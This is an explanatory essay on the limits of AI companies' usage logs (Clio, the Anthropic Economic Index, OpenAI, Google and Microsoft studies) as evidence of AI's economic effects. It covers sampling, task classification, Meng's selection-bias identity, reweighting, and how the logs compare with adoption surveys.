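# What AI Companies' Usage Logs Cannot Show About the Effects of AI

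## What do developers' usage logs record?

A usage log is an AI provider's record of the requests people send to its system and the replies the system returns. The companies behind the main chat assistants (OpenAI with ChatGPT, Anthropic with Claude, Google with Gemini, Microsoft with Copilot) collect these records as a by-product of the service, because every request passes through their servers. In the past few years they have also begun to study the logs. Typically they sample conversations, have a language model sort each one by subject or kind of work, and publish the share in each category.

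Developers offer these proportions as evidence about the wider world. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) argued in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* that tracking use in this way gives policymakers early warning of changes in work. Whether logs can support such a claim depends on what each entry represents, and outsiders rarely see the entries. Anthropic has written that a handful of labs hold the data on real-world use. In a 2026 pilot, it let three outside research institutions design and run their own studies with the privacy tool its staff use. The tool, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), is the best documented of its kind.

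### From a conversation to a statistic

Clio's designers wanted to learn what people do with Claude without having employees read millions of private conversations. In the system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*, Claude reads the conversations and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them.

In an invented example, the owner of a small tile shop pastes in a letter to a builder who is two months late in paying an invoice. She asks Claude to make it firmer, then to add a sentence about interest on late payments, and then she closes the window.

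Her conversation first has to be sampled. For the published results, Anthropic sampled at random from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai and excluded business customers. Her chance of selection also depends on the sampling method. If Anthropic samples whole conversations, her short exchange is as likely to be selected as a programming session with two hundred messages, but if it samples Claude's individual replies and then keeps one per conversation, the long session is far more likely to be selected. Tamkin and colleagues used the first method for their general picture of use, which covered a million conversations from one week in October 2024, and the second for their comparison of languages.

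Clio then extracts features of the conversation, which its designers call facets. A simple program can count the turns, while a small, cheap Claude model answers set questions about the transcript, such as what the user wanted, which language she wrote in, and how worrying the exchange is on a scale from 1 to 5. The designers prompt the model to answer in at most two sentences and to leave out names and other identifying details. The summary of the tile shop's conversation might read "make a payment reminder to a customer firmer and add a line on late-payment interest", which omits the builder's name and nearly everything else about him.

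Software then turns that summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that works like a position on a map, with summaries of similar meaning close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, groups the summaries into a chosen number of clusters, each centered on the average position of its members. Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret because abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated traffic they could send without forming a separate cluster.

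A larger Claude model labels each cluster. It reads fifty summaries from inside the cluster and fifty similar ones from just outside it, then writes a description and a name of at most ten words. The shop owner's exchange might be filed under "Revise payment reminders to customers". Further rounds combine small clusters into broader ones, and at the broadest level the exchange may be one of many thousands under business writing.

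Clio then keeps only the clusters that draw on enough different accounts and conversations, and a model deletes any cluster whose description still contains private information. This protects privacy well. Tamkin and colleagues ran an automated audit on 5,000 conversations and found private information in about 10 per cent of the raw transcripts, 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. But the size thresholds also remove rare uses, including dangerous ones, so for safety investigations Anthropic switches them off and allows a few authorised staff to trace results back to accounts.

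In a test on 19,476 synthetic transcripts whose topics the researchers knew in advance, Clio put 94 per cent into the right broad category. For a second synthetic set about harmful topics, the figure was 84 per cent. People who checked 200 real summaries by hand judged 96 per cent of them accurate, and most of the failures came from long conversations that covered several topics. These accuracy rates are respectable, but they concern only the text, so they cannot show whether the shop owner ever sent the letter.

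### From a topic to an occupation

Nearly all the researchers match conversations to work tasks using O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that breaks each occupation into its typical tasks. It holds almost 20,000 task statements, too many to give a model at once, so Handa and colleagues arranged them as a tree with 12 branches at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 tasks at the bottom. A model first checks whether the conversation could involve an occupational task. If so, Claude picks a branch at each level until it reaches one task. The tile-shop letter would probably be matched to notifying customers of overdue accounts, which O*NET lists among the duties of bill collectors.

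The researchers then split each task's conversations equally among the occupations that perform it. The chat share of a task or occupation is the fraction of a platform's sampled conversations assigned to it. In the first Anthropic sample, computer and mathematical occupations had a chat share of 37.2 per cent. The researchers hand-checked 150 assignments and accepted 95.3 per cent at the top level of the tree and 86 per cent at the bottom. They had to take those 150 from conversations on which users had sent feedback, and they acknowledge that these probably differ from ordinary ones.

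Handa and colleagues also used the privacy threshold to decide which tasks showed AI use. A task qualified only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts, so a task that four people brought to Claude counted the same as one nobody brought. By this rule, about 36 per cent of occupations showed use in at least a quarter of their tasks. In *Working with AI*, a Microsoft study of Copilot, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) varied a similar cutoff and found that the share of workers who appeared affected changed a great deal. They concluded that usage data can rank occupations against one another but cannot reliably support absolute figures.

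Tomlinson and colleagues also doubted that a model can pick the right one of 20,000 tasks. About thirty occupations have their own version of "write a program", and a transcript seldom reveals which occupation the user has. So they sorted conversations into 332 broader work activities, which many occupations share. They labelled each conversation once for what the user was trying to get done and once for what the AI did. When someone asks how to print a document, for example, the user's activity is operating office equipment and the AI's is training a person to use it. In 40 per cent of conversations the two sets of labels had nothing in common, so the same conversation can count towards quite different occupations depending on which side the researcher labels.

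### The main programmes

Anthropic has turned its first paper into a series, the Anthropic Economic Index. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer extra questions about each transcript, including how complex the task was and whether Claude had succeeded at it. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai and from its API, the interface through which other companies build Claude into their own products. For the June edition, Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling, began to classify what each conversation produced (such as a report, an explanation or a piece of code), and linked the logs of about 9,700 users to their survey answers. Anthropic said it ran the survey because "usage data only carries so much information".

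OpenAI's comparable work began with *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), which covered consumer accounts but not the ones that employers buy. Its July 2026 report, *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), includes the department or role that users stated when they signed up for a business plan, which most of the other reports lack. Google published last, with the largest sample. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand et al., 2026) pooled data from the Gemini app, the conversational search product AI Mode and the Gemini API. It matched clusters of conversations, rather than single conversations, to O*NET tasks, dropped every cluster with fewer than ten users, and sorted everything unrelated to work by the categories of the American Time Use Survey.

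| Study | Period of the data | Sample | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomlinson and colleagues (Microsoft) | January to September 2024 | About 200,000 US conversations with the free Bing Copilot, half of them chosen because the user had clicked thumbs up or down | Users outside the US; other Microsoft products |
| Handa and colleagues (Anthropic) | 16 to 23 December 2024 for the task analysis | 1 million Claude.ai conversations, Free and Pro plans | Business customers; all API traffic |
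| Iscenko and colleagues (Google) | 6 to 19 April 2026 | 14,653,926 interactions | Content of paid API requests; Workspace, Translate, AI Overviews and other products |
| Anthropic, June 2026 edition | Spring 2026, sampled continuously | Chat, the agents Cowork and Claude Code, and direct API traffic | API traffic that does not run directly through Anthropic |
| Chin and Richmond (OpenAI) | Published July 2026 | Over 800,000 work messages from individual accounts of US users in eight occupation groups | Enterprise users; people who gave no role; all other occupations |

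The excluded Google products include several with more than a billion users each, and work made up only 14 per cent of the conversational use that Iscenko and colleagues captured. Companies also run narrower studies with the same methods. In November 2026 Anthropic published one on scientific research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, it drew on 207,049 sessions and found that a third of the Claude sessions were devoted to data analysis.

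### What logs do better than other sources

No survey has a sample nearly this large, and few are as cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running 100,000 conversations through Clio costs $48.81.

The speed of usage logs is just as hard to match. Anthropic's continuous sampling showed that recipe requests run at 2.3 times their average level at six in the evening, and that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A quarterly questionnaire would have trouble detecting either pattern. Speed matters more for AI than for most technologies because the products change between questionnaires. Use of Anthropic's agents, which work for long stretches on their own, has grown so quickly that the company says chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use Claude.

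Logs also record how people use AI in more detail than surveys do. A survey can ask a marketing manager whether she uses AI at work, and perhaps for which of ten purposes. Handa and colleagues found marketing managers' tasks in market research and strategy in the logs, but not consulting on product specifications or coordinating trade shows. Clustering conversations also reveals uses that survey writers would be unlikely to ask about. Tamkin and colleagues found a sizeable group of people asking Claude to interpret dreams, and a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation in the network broke the rules.

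The strongest argument for usage logs is that they record what people did. Survey respondents forget, round off, and may not want to admit that they used a chatbot. Handa and colleagues call their approach more accurate than self-report for this reason, and they are right about what people typed. But they go too far when they describe the result as use "in the workplace". Their own check classed 23 per cent of the conversations that had passed the occupational screening as unrelated to work. They kept these because most still matched some occupation's tasks. Planning a trip, for instance, matches the work of a travel agent, so a family planning a holiday raises travel agents' share of the chats.

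### What one entry stands for

The unit in all of these studies is a request or a bundle of requests, and it differs between companies. Anthropic counts conversations, OpenAI counts single messages (a model reads up to nine earlier messages for context), and Google counts interactions. The size of the unit also varies within one company's data. Anthropic counts a chat as one entry, and also a session in Claude Code, its coding agent. In the June 2026 data, the median chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

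One person can also produce many entries. Handa and colleagues recounted their data by account and got almost the same distribution across occupations, which suggests that heavy users did not dominate the sample. But an account does not include the user's employer, age or wage unless the company asks for them. Researchers mostly have only the text, from which a model infers whether the user was at work, at school or at leisure.

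The task in a message doesn't reliably show the sender's occupation either. Chin and Richmond could test this because they had the senders' stated roles. They set aside 61.5 per cent of the messages as generic, such as the emailing and scheduling that everyone does. Of the rest, 43.5 per cent concerned tasks that O*NET associates with an occupation other than the sender's, and among customer-experience staff the figure was 77 per cent. The sample covers eight office occupations, and the result depends on how Chin and Richmond drew the boundaries between them, so the exact rate may not hold elsewhere. Still, anyone who infers occupations from tasks will often be wrong, as when the owner of the tile shop is counted as a bill collector.

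A log entry does not record the outcome of using AI. Chin and Richmond say they did not observe whether anyone used the output, how good it was, how much time it saved, or whether the user could have managed without AI. The most-quoted statistic from these studies, the split between augmentation (AI helps a person do a task) and automation (AI does the task for them), is based only on the form of the conversation. Handa and colleagues classed 57 per cent of conversations as augmentation and 43 per cent as automation. The shop owner's exchange would probably count as augmentation because she came back with a second request. If she had pasted in the letter, copied the reply and left, it would count as automation, though the builder would have received much the same letter.

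Such a record leaves out four groups of effects. It has no entries for people who do not use AI, such as a rival tile merchant who writes his own reminders. It also has none for third parties, meaning people affected by AI use who are neither the user nor the provider, such as the builder. Workers who lost a job or never got one because of AI are missing too. If the owner used to pay a bookkeeper to chase invoices, the transcript would not show it. Anthropic's log also does not include what she does with ChatGPT or with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run where the developer cannot see its use.

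## Why can a larger log not fill the gaps?

A larger sample would fill some of the gaps in usage logs. Some tasks fell below Handa and colleagues' privacy threshold, and more of them would have cleared it with ten times the data. But even a log of every conversation anyone has ever had with Claude would contain nothing about the rival tile merchant, the builder, the bookkeeper or the shop owner's use of ChatGPT. These gaps are structural, meaning that more data of the same kind would not fill them. There are three kinds of structural gap, and each needs different evidence to fill it.

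### Missing people, effects on others and non-events

Some people have no chance of appearing in the log. *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples* (2023) defines coverage probability as the probability that a member of the population belongs to the frame, the pool from which the sample comes. The frame for Anthropic's log is the people who use Claude. People who don't use AI have a coverage probability of zero, as do people who use only ChatGPT or an open-weight model on their own computer. Linking the log to a survey, as Anthropic did in its June 2026 report, adds detail about people already in the log but no new people, because the respondents are Claude users too.

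Logs could narrow only one gap, the use of other companies' models, and only if the companies pooled them. Pooled logs would still omit people who run a model offline and people who don't use any model.

Other effects fall on people who did not make the logged request. The builder may well have his own Claude account, but his entries would show what he asked Claude, and the shop owner's letter would reach him by post. So even a log covering every adult in the country would miss most effects on third parties.

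The last kind of gap concerns things that did not happen. If the shop owner stops paying a bookkeeper to chase invoices, there is no record of the hours the bookkeeper didn't bill or the job advertisement the owner didn't write. Workers who lost a job or never got one belong mainly here, although the kinds overlap, because these workers are also third parties to somebody else's AI use and may be non-users. The absence is the hardest part to observe because even the people affected may not know about it, such as a graduate who would have applied for a job that no firm advertised.

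### What a chat share contains

Missing people cause trouble as soon as a developer moves from the share of chats on a task to a claim about the economy. The economists Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, set out the arithmetic in a deliberately simple model. They treat the economy as a list of tasks and give each task three numbers: its share of all work (w), its adoption rate, meaning the fraction of people doing the task who use AI for it (a), and the number of chats that one use takes (n). With the total amount of work set to 1,

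chats on a task = w × a × n

The task's chat share is this product divided by the total for all tasks, so any of the three quantities can make it high. Suppose drafting reports makes up 10 per cent of all work, 20 per cent of the people who do it use AI, and each use takes one chat. Suppose programming makes up 2 per cent of all work, 50 per cent of the people who do it use AI, and each use takes two chats. Both products are 0.02, so the two tasks have the same chat share, although programmers are two and a half times as likely to use AI.

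An analyst can get the work shares from outside the log. Bick and colleagues suggest combining employment figures with O*NET's ratings of how important each task is to an occupation. The adoption rate is harder to get, because its denominator includes everyone who did the task without AI, whom the log does not record.

The same model gives the effect on output. Let g be the proportional gain when a worker uses AI for a task, so that 0.2 means 20 per cent more output. The rise in total output is then the sum, over all tasks, of w × a × g. Now assume that every task takes the same number of chats per use. The n cancels, and a task's chat share, c, becomes

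c = (w × a) / A

where A is the sum of w × a over all tasks, or the fraction of all work that people do with AI. Rearranging gives w × a = A × c, and putting that into the sum for output gives

rise in output = A × (sum of c × g)

The part in brackets is the average gain per task, weighted by chats. A developer can estimate it from a log if it also has good figures for the gain on each task. But A is not in the log. Suppose the chat-weighted gain is 20 per cent. If people use AI for 5 per cent of all work, output rises by 1 per cent, and if they use it for half of all work, output rises by 10 per cent. Each task's share of chats is the same in both cases, because if every adoption rate rises tenfold, so do the chats on every task. More conversations would make the estimate of the 20 per cent more precise, but would not show whether output rises by 1 or 10 per cent.

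A provider knows its total number of chats as well as the shares, but that total depends on the amount of work in the economy and the number of chats per use as well as on A. The number of chats per use changes with the product. In Anthropic's data, blog posts took far fewer prompts in Claude Code than in chat. Traffic can rise because more people use AI or because the same people use it more, and the total leaves out traffic to other companies.

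The adoption figure that headlines report is the share of workers who use AI for anything in their jobs, which was 45 per cent in Bick and colleagues' May 2026 survey. This share is higher than A because most of those workers use AI for only some of their tasks, so multiplying the 20 per cent gain by 45 per cent would overstate the rise in output.

The assumption that every use takes the same number of chats also matters. Suppose half of all AI-assisted work is editing, which takes one chat and brings a gain of 10 per cent, and half is programming, which takes ten chats and brings a gain of 50 per cent. The true average gain is 30 per cent, but programming supplies ten of every eleven chats, so the average across chats is about 46 per cent. A larger log would again make this figure more precise without bringing it closer to 30 per cent.

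Developers need a value for A. Bick and colleagues point out that Tamkin and McCrory (2025) of Anthropic assumed universal adoption for the tasks that suit AI when they estimated economy-wide gains from Claude conversations. That is a legitimate way to calculate the gains AI could produce, but not the gains it has produced so far.

Even with a correct A, the formula accounts only for missing people. The version above holds each task's share of work fixed, so it leaves out a bookkeeper's lost hours. The gain g measures the output of the person using the AI, so it excludes any cost to the builder.

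### Error in large samples that nobody drew at random

The chat-share formula is specific to AI logs, but survey statistics has a more general result about large, unrepresentative datasets. Government statisticians had been asking whether a small random survey is more trustworthy than a huge set of records that were not drawn at random. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) answers this question with an identity for the error of a sample average.

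Take a population of workers and something that varies among them, such as whether they use AI to write letters (1 for yes, 0 for no). A log contains some of these workers. Then

average in the log − average in the population = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the log. The term containing f shrinks as the log grows and reaches zero when the log includes everyone. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much the quantity varies across the population. It is zero if all workers are alike and 0.5 if they split evenly on a yes-or-no question. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between the quantity and whether a person is in the log. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. It is zero when inclusion is unrelated to the quantity and positive when people with high values are more likely to be in the log.

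To prove the identity, we assign each worker a second number, 1 if the log includes them and 0 if it does not. The log's average equals the population average of the two numbers multiplied together, divided by f. Subtracting the population average of the quantity leaves the covariance of the two numbers divided by f. That covariance is their correlation times their standard deviations. The standard deviation of the inclusion number is √(f × (1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives the middle term. The identity is therefore exact and needs no assumption about how people got into the log, although it does require the recorded values to be right.

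To see what a biased sample is worth, Meng asked how large a simple random sample would have the same expected squared error. For a random sample of m people from a large population, that error is σ²/m. Setting it equal to the square of the identity's right-hand side and solving for m gives

m = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

If the dataset covers 1 per cent of the population and the correlation is 0.005, then f / (1 − f) is 0.0101, ρ² is 0.000025, and m is 404. In Meng's example, the 2016 US presidential election, 1 per cent of eligible voters was about 2.3 million people. With that correlation, their answers give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 people chosen at random.

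In a tied race, a correlation of 0.005 arises if 0.95 per cent of one candidate's supporters answer the pollsters and 1.05 per cent of the other's do. This small difference puts the first candidate on 47.5 per cent in the sample instead of 50. An analyst who treated the 2.3 million responses as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.06 points, although the estimate is 2.5 points off. Meng concluded that more data can make us more confident in a wrong answer.

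A larger dataset helps when it covers nearly the whole population. Meng judged that a dataset covering 80 per cent of a population would probably give better estimates than a 1 per cent survey with a 60 per cent response rate, if people were missing from both for similar reasons, but was much less confident if the dataset covered only 50 per cent. One provider's log of AI use at work covers far less than 80 per cent of the workforce, and it can't cover more than the share who use that provider's product.

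Usage logs can also have correlations far above 0.005. Suppose half of all workers use AI, and someone tries to estimate that half from a log. Everyone in the log uses AI, so the log's answer is 100 per cent. The identity shows what happens as the log grows:

| Fraction of workers in the log | ρ | √((1 − f) / f) | σ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.10 | 9.95 | 0.5 | 50 points |
| 10 per cent | 0.33 | 3.00 | 0.5 | 50 points |
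| 50 per cent (every user) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 50 points |

As the log grows, the correlation rises exactly as fast as the middle term falls, so a log of any size is only as informative as a random sample of one person. No developer would estimate adoption this way, but a claim about the hours that AI saves the average worker contains the same kind of error if the average comes from users alone.

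### How the identity has fared in practice

Meng's result has been tested in a few cases where an official count revealed the true average. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues) compared three surveys with the official record of first COVID-19 doses in early 2021. A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week and overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points in May. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by the polling firm Ipsos through random sampling of postal addresses, was about 4 points off. In April, the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

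Elections are the other regular check. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated Meng's analysis on a 2024 survey of 60,000 Americans and found that it again had too few Trump voters, even though the survey firm had matched its respondents to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were as informative as a random sample of 19 people, and the 85 in Vermont were as informative as a random sample of 12. Texas had about fifty times as many respondents as Vermont, but the extra respondents added only as much information as seven randomly sampled people.

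Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the Facebook survey, disputed the lesson in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination but said they had built it to detect changes and compare places, and that a steady bias does little harm to those uses. They calculated that, by the summer, it would have taken a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000 people a week to match the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate. They also objected that the identity leaves out measurement error, such as misreporting by respondents.

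They are right about rankings, as Tomlinson and colleagues were about Copilot data. Their argument about trends is weaker. Bradley and colleagues found that the Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated the rise as well as the level. There is even less reason to expect a steady bias in AI logs, because prices, product launches and business contracts all change who uses the platforms, as Yin and Ogut (2026) note in *Who Uses AI?*. If the share of chats about legal work doubles, lawyers may have taken up AI, or a law firm may have signed a contract. Taking measurement error into account makes matters worse for logs, because a model's guess about the task can be wrong even when the log includes the right people.

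A developer cannot calculate the correlation between being in its log and the outcome it wants to measure from the log alone, because everyone in the log is included. Meng and Chooi could calculate it for election surveys only because the votes were eventually counted. Chooi then applied the 2016 correlations to the raw 2024 survey and cut the typical error in Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5, which shows that a bias can be corrected once someone has measured it against the truth. AI use has no equivalent final count, so the measurement has to come from a separate source.

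### What reweighting can and cannot repair

The usual remedy for an unbalanced sample is to weight it. If programmers make up 30 per cent of the people in a log and 3 per cent of the workforce, each programmer counts as a tenth of a person, and people in under-represented occupations count for more. In general, each person's weight is 1 divided by their chance of being in the sample. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and Wu, 2018) gives the conditions under which this works, and usage logs do not easily meet two of them.

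Weighting can correct a log only if, among people who look alike on the characteristics used for weighting, inclusion is unrelated to the quantity being measured. Weighting by occupation corrects the mix of occupations, but it assumes that accountants who use Claude resemble those who don't. The Household Pulse survey was weighted by education, race, age and sex, yet its estimate of vaccine uptake in late May 2021 was still more than ten points too high. In Yin and Ogut's analysis of AI logs, reweighting to match the workforce removed 42 to 93 per cent of some estimated employment effects but could not correct for selection within occupations. Weighting by occupation also requires knowing each user's correct occupation, which a log seldom contains.

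The other condition is that everyone in the population has some chance of being included. Chen and colleagues note that this fails when some people are certain to be left out, but they do not pursue the problem. A person with no chance of inclusion would need a weight of 1 divided by 0, and the log has no entry to attach it to. According to *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2018), extending a pattern to such people can rest only on subjective belief. In the example of the half-adopting workforce, an analyst could weight the log until its mix of occupations matched the country's, and it would still show that 100 per cent of workers use AI.

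Uneven weights increase one term of the error even when they reduce another. In Meng's version of the identity for weighted averages, the middle term becomes √((1 − f + v²) / f), where v is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The total error therefore rises unless the weights reduce the correlation enough to compensate. The effective sample size that survey reports usually give reflects only this unevenness. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that it does not account for the selection bias that remains after weighting, so a developer could weight its log, report a large effective sample size and still be badly wrong.

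Weighting cannot show effects on other people or what did not happen, because the log has no record of either. Counting the shop owner's conversation ten times gives ten shop owners with ten firm letters, but it adds no information about builders. It adds none about bookkeepers either, since no conversation records what happened to the bookkeeper's hours.

Even the part of the gap that can be repaired requires data from outside the log. Chen and colleagues show that people's chances of being included in a sample cannot be estimated from the sample alone. Their method needs a second, random survey of the whole population, including people who never appear in the log, that records the same background characteristics. A developer that pays for such a survey can also use it to ask people directly whether they use AI, and for which tasks.

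## What do the logs miss about people who do not use AI?

Bick and colleagues run a survey of this kind. Since August 2025, they have asked Americans aged 18 to 64 which tasks they do at work and which of those they do with generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request). The survey includes people who do a task without AI, so it gives the adoption rate, which is required for the chat-share formula and which logs do not contain.

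### Asking about tasks

The data come from four waves of an online labour market survey, in August and November 2025 and February and May 2026, with about 5,000 people in each. O*NET lists thousands of tasks, too many for one questionnaire, so respondents type in their job title and software matches it to an occupation. They then see the ten work activities that O*NET rates as most important in that occupation. They tick the ones they do, 4.7 on average, and then the ones for which they regularly use AI. A bookkeeper who ticks six activities and uses AI for one of them counts as a user for that activity and a non-user for the other five.

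The survey company, Qualtrics, recruits its panel online and pays for completed questionnaires, so the respondents are not a random sample. Bick and colleagues corrected for this by raking, which means they adjusted the weights to match the government's Current Population Survey on one characteristic at a time, and repeated the process until all the characteristics matched at once. These included sex, age, race, education, marital status, income, region, employment and occupation. As a check, they compared the two surveys on characteristics they had not used in the weighting. The distribution of workers across industries correlated at 0.94 with the government's figures, and the distribution of earnings was also similar, though slightly high at the top.

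### Widespread but shallow

In four out of five occupations, more than 20 per cent of workers use generative AI for their job, but only one occupation in six is above 70 per cent. Rates for single tasks are lower. Two tasks in five are above 20 per cent, and fewer than 3 per cent of tasks are above 50. The highest rate is 61 per cent, for reading documents to gather technical information. Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". Workers in the same occupation use AI for different parts of the job, so an occupation can have a high rate even if there is no task that nearly all of them do with AI.

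Non-users often work alongside users and do the same tasks. A worker's detailed occupation accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in who uses AI at work. The task accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raises the 11 per cent to only 13 per cent, but accounting for each person's general inclination to use AI raises it to 44 per cent.

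Weighting a log by occupation and demographics would therefore leave most of the difference between users and non-users uncorrected.

The gap between people who use AI and people who don't may also be widening. Among current users, those who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. Bick and colleagues also estimated that when a worker's use of AI across their other tasks rises by 10 percentage points, the chance of using it for a given task rises by 5 to 7 points. They interpret this as workers applying what they learn on one task to others. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the estimate became too imprecise to use when they compared workers within the same detailed occupation.

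Researchers without adoption data often fall back on occupational exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do. The best of the six scores that Bick and colleagues tested accounted for 53 per cent of the differences in adoption between occupations. Some of the misses were large. One widely used score implied that 54 per cent of receptionists would use AI, and 8 per cent did. For bank tellers the figures were 52 and 18 per cent. Bick and colleagues suspect confidential data, compliance rules and a lack of technical skills. (Low adoption does not mean that AI leaves a job alone, since an employer can install an automated phone system that the receptionist never touches.)

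### The survey against the logs

For each of 332 work activities, Bick and colleagues calculated its share of all the AI-assisted tasks that workers reported in the survey, and compared these shares with those in three companies' logs. The correlation was 0.11 for OpenAI, 0.34 for Anthropic and 0.10 for Microsoft. The logs also correlated only weakly with one another, at 0.38 between OpenAI and Anthropic and 0.08 between Anthropic and Microsoft.

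A few activities account for most of the disagreement. The table shows the largest activity in each source as a percentage of its AI use.

| Work activity | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing texts | 15.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Designing software and computer systems | 0.5 | 16.7 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Looking up information | 3.5 | 0.7 | 23.2 | 0.5 |
| Directing an organisation's operations | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 4.1 |

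The gap for editing comes largely from the way O*NET describes work. Some of its activities are basic actions, such as editing a document, while others are broader purposes that take many such actions, such as directing an organisation's operations. O*NET lists editing only for occupations in which it is a separate duty, and these employ 2.4 per cent of workers. Everyone else edits as part of a larger activity. For example, a lawyer who asks ChatGPT to tighten a clause is, in O*NET's terms, preparing legal documents. But the classifying model seldom has information about the user's occupation, so it classifies the request by its wording, as editing.

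The differences support this explanation. Among the activities with a larger share in OpenAI's log than in the survey, one accounts for 59 per cent of the total squared difference. Among those with a smaller share, the largest contributor accounts for 25 per cent. We would expect this if a few general categories absorbed conversations that belong in many specific ones.

The 150-fold gap in editing does not show that OpenAI's data overstate it by that much, because the survey never offers editing as an option to most workers and counts a worker once per task whether they use AI for it every hour or once a week. When earlier waves asked about basic actions directly, writing was the most common use of AI at work, as it is in OpenAI's data. Classification explains only part of the mismatch between the survey and the logs. Grouping the 332 activities into nine broad ones raises the survey's correlation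 with the OpenAI and Anthropic logs to a little under 0.6, but leaves it at 0.20 for Microsoft's. Bick and colleagues think that differences between the platforms' users contribute, but could not say how much.

Because of this mismatch, dividing a task's share of chats by the share of the workforce that does the task is also an unreliable way to estimate adoption. On OpenAI's data, this ratio would be almost zero for directing operations, although 34 per cent of the people who do that task said in the survey that they use AI for it. The ratio for editing would be far higher than for nearly every other task.

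### Why surveys give different adoption rates

Other organisations have asked simpler questions of better samples. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) both use panels recruited by random sampling. So do two polls that the research group Epoch AI ran with the polling firm Ipsos, published as Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) and Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). In Europe, national statistical offices run the surveys, and Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) gives the results.

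The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) summarises a survey in which businesses report their own AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights the answers by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census figures with a survey of executives.

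| Source | Date | What it counts | Per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | May 2026 | US workers aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for their job | 45 |
| Gallup | August 2026 | US employees who use AI at work a few times a year or more | 53 |
| Gallup | August 2026 | The same, a few times a week or more | 32 |
| Gallup | August 2026 | The same, daily | 16 |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | Employed US adults who use chatbots for work | 38 |
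| Ipsos | March 2026 | Americans who used an AI service in the past week | 50 |
| Epoch AI | July 2026 | US workers doing a given task who use AI for it, across ten tasks | 25 to 57 |
| U.S. Census Bureau | December 2025 to May 2026 | US businesses that use AI | 17 to 20 |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | November 2025 to January 2026 | The same, weighted by employment | 32 |
| Allen | November 2025 | US labour force working at firms that use AI, according to executives | 78 |
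| Eurostat | 2025 | EU residents aged 16 to 74 who used generative AI in the past three months | 33 |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from what each survey counts. Gallup's 53, 32 and 16 per cent describe the same employees in the same month and differ only in how often someone must use AI to be counted. The Census business survey counts each firm once, whether it employs two people or twenty thousand. Allen notes that firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1 per cent of US firms but employ 56 per cent of the workforce, and they adopt AI more than small firms do. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*, a Census survey in June 2025 found that 57 per cent of Americans had used AI tools, but the survey asked whether anyone in the household had.

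Weighting raises the Census figure from 18 to 32 per cent, still far below the 78 per cent in the survey of executives. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report AI use as an efficiency measure, and that businesses answering the Census may think only of substantial use. The executives' figure also depends on the definition of AI, and fell to 54 per cent when the survey asked only about language models.

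The wording of a survey question can greatly change the reported rate of AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about use in any business function. Reported adoption among manufacturers rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159 per cent, with the change. Factories are very unlikely to have adopted AI that quickly in the few weeks between questionnaires. Under the new wording, just over 21 per cent of all businesses reported using AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed.

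The disagreement over the trend is harder to explain. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed 25,146 US workers in six waves, using much of Bick and colleagues' wording. They found that adoption at work levelled off in the mid-to-high 30s per cent in late 2025. Bick and colleagues' series reached 41 per cent that November after its fastest quarterly growth yet. The levels are close, but only the first survey shows adoption stalling. The two teams use different commercial panels, which may be the reason.

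### Who the non-users are

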